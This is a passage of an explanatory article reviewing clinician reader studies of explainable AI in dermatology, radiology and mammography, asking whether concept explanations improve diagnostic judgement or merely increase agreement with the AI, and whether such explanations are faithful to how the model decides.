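In every study that included a round without AI, the AI's answer helped much more than the explanation did. Only the second melanoma study found a statistically significant benefit from adding explanations. The fetal age study may have missed a small benefit, because its statistical test treated the three rounds as if each had different participants.

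In the first melanoma study, explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%, although their accuracy barely changed. On a scale from 1 to 10, their trust averaged 6.95 when the AI had strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not, even though the explanations showed them whether the evidence was strong. Even with explanations, the clinicians were less accurate than the AI, which reached 81% on its test images.

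The gain of 2.8 percentage points in the second study means that each dermatologist correctly diagnosed, on average, less than half an image more. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found an effect and the first study did not: the new AI was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image.

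Some of the gain could also come from seeing the images a second time or from getting used to the task. The dermatologists always diagnosed the images first with AI support but no explanations, then with explanations a few weeks later, and no group saw the images twice without explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, which makes memory an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out practice. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have controlled for this.

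It is also unclear which clinicians benefit. In the first study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely examined such images had the highest accuracy when the AI gave its diagnosis without explanations, and their accuracy fell the most when it added explanations. The second study, which measured experience in years, found no such relationship.

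### Better judgement or more agreement?

An explanation can raise accuracy simply by persuading doctors to agree with the AI more often. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the AI is right in a share a of cases. If an explanation makes doctors agree with it more often, by r percentage points when it is right and by w points when it is wrong, their accuracy changes by

a × r − (1 − a) × w

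For the first study's AI, a is 0.81, so an explanation that raised agreement by 5 points, whether the AI was right or wrong, would improve accuracy by 4.05 − 0.95 = 3.1 points. This would be possible even if the explanation were entirely false, and the doctors would be no better at telling good advice from bad. For them to get better at that, r has to be large and w close to zero or negative.

In the first study, explanations raised clinicians' overall agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. This second increase could be chance, but it could also be as large as 11 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The study found no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

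In the second study, the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker made 400 diagnoses in total in each round. With explanations, they agreed with the AI in 355 cases instead of 342 and got about nine more diagnoses right. That means roughly 11 more agreements with correct advice and two more with wrong advice. Because the AI was right 86.5% of the time, we would expect this split if the explanations were equally persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong.

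These numbers are tiny, and the improvement in this group was not statistically significant. Persuasion also may not account for all of the gain. In the webcam group, accuracy rose by 3.2 points overall, but agreement hardly changed among the cases with eye-tracking data (from 302 to 303 of 353).

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed (about 23 versus 17 with explanations, and 20 versus 14 without), so they evidently examined those cases more closely. But when the AI was wrong, their eye movements did not differ significantly between the rounds with and without explanations, so the explanations don't seem to have prompted a closer look when it was most needed.

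### When the advice is wrong

The most direct test of concept scores when the model's advice is wrong involved only six radiologists. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) used Proto-Caps, a model that predicts the malignancy of lung nodules from named findings. They chose 36 nodules so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them. For 12 nodules the radiologists saw only the malignancy prediction, for another 12 they also saw scores for the findings, and for the other 12 they saw both the scores and prototypes, which are typical example images for each finding.

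When the network was right, the radiologists became more accurate with fuller explanations. When it was wrong, scores alone left their accuracy about the same as with no explanation, but scores with prototypes lowered it. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with fuller explanations, while their confidence in correct ones stayed much the same.

Five of the same six radiologists said that the scores had helped them judge malignancy, and three said so of the prototypes, so asking only for their opinions would not have revealed the harm.

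The results need some caution. Each version of the output came with a different set of nodules, only six of them wrongly predicted, so one set may have been harder. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan and had no patient history, which may have made them easier to sway. "Wrong" means only that the prediction differed from other radiologists' ratings. The predictions in the study were also wrong half the time, whereas the reported accuracy of Proto-Caps is 93%. In normal use, doctors would therefore see fewer mistakes but might also be less alert to them.

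In a larger experiment with a similarly discouraging result, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. According to the 2026 review, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so poor network output can't be the reason.

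The two studies in the review that improved resistance to wrong advice were designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians received evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers received similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Concept explanations could similarly list the findings that count against the AI's diagnosis next to those that support it. A radiologist would then read "spiculated margin, but stable in size and calcified" instead of only findings that point to cancer. This would need to be tested, since a longer list also takes longer to read.

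### Corrections by real clinicians

In the two melanoma studies and the lung nodule study, clinicians could disagree with a finding, but they could not correct it and get a new diagnosis. The ability to make such corrections is the main advantage claimed for concept bottleneck models, and it is still unclear how well it works in practice. The encouraging results for knee X-rays came from a simulation in which the simulated doctor was always right.

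Real doctors make mistakes, so their corrections to a network's findings can make the input to the diagnosis less accurate. For example, a network might correctly judge whether a blue-white veil is present in 80% of images, and a dermatologist in 75%. If the dermatologist overrides the network every time they disagree, the corrected findings are just the dermatologist's own, and accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. To improve the input, the dermatologist has to be more accurate than the network on that finding, or be good at choosing which disagreements to act on.

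The displayed scores may also influence the clinician checking them. A dermatologist who reads "blue-white veil: present" might see a veil in a borderline image where they would otherwise have seen none. Researchers could measure this by having clinicians record their findings before and after seeing the network's scores.

A doctor who disagrees with an AI that gives only a diagnosis can ignore it and make their own, which takes no extra time. Correcting an AI's findings is worthwhile only if the recomputed diagnosis helps the doctor do better than they would by ignoring the AI. A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to a system with editable findings or to the same system with the findings locked, then comparing their final diagnoses and the time they took.

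### Why a useful explanation can still be unfaithful

If two networks show clinicians in a reader study the same diagnoses and findings, the clinicians will do equally well with both, even if one network computes its diagnosis from the findings and the other ignores them. Measuring liking, trust or accuracy therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful. In a framework by Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness, while tests on the model itself establish faithfulness. They recommend doing the tests on the model first, so that clinicians don't spend time on explanations that misrepresent how it works.

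The two melanoma studies come close to a real example. The first AI diagnoses a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so those features decide the diagnosis. The second has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that Chanda and colleagues could also train it on images without annotations. Changing a feature in the second AI would not change its diagnosis. Yet the statistically significant gain in accuracy came from the study with the second AI. The studies differed in too many ways to suggest that unfaithful explanations work better, but the gain can't be evidence that the diagnosis depended on the listed features.

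Even the first AI's explanations only partly reflected how it made its diagnoses. It counts only melanoma features and classifies a lesion as a mole if it finds fewer than two. An accurate explanation for a mole would therefore have been that the AI had not found enough signs of melanoma. Instead, the explanations listed features of moles, most often "melanoma simulator", a category that one annotator had chosen for most of the moles in the training data. Many clinicians disagreed with that description.

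A list of concepts can help doctors by reminding them what to look for, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. The radiologists in the study by Gallée and colleagues said that the explanations drew their attention back to the criteria for malignancy. A printed checklist might do the same, so researchers could test how much the AI's findings add by giving one group of clinicians the diagnosis with a blank checklist and another group the diagnosis with the AI's findings filled in.
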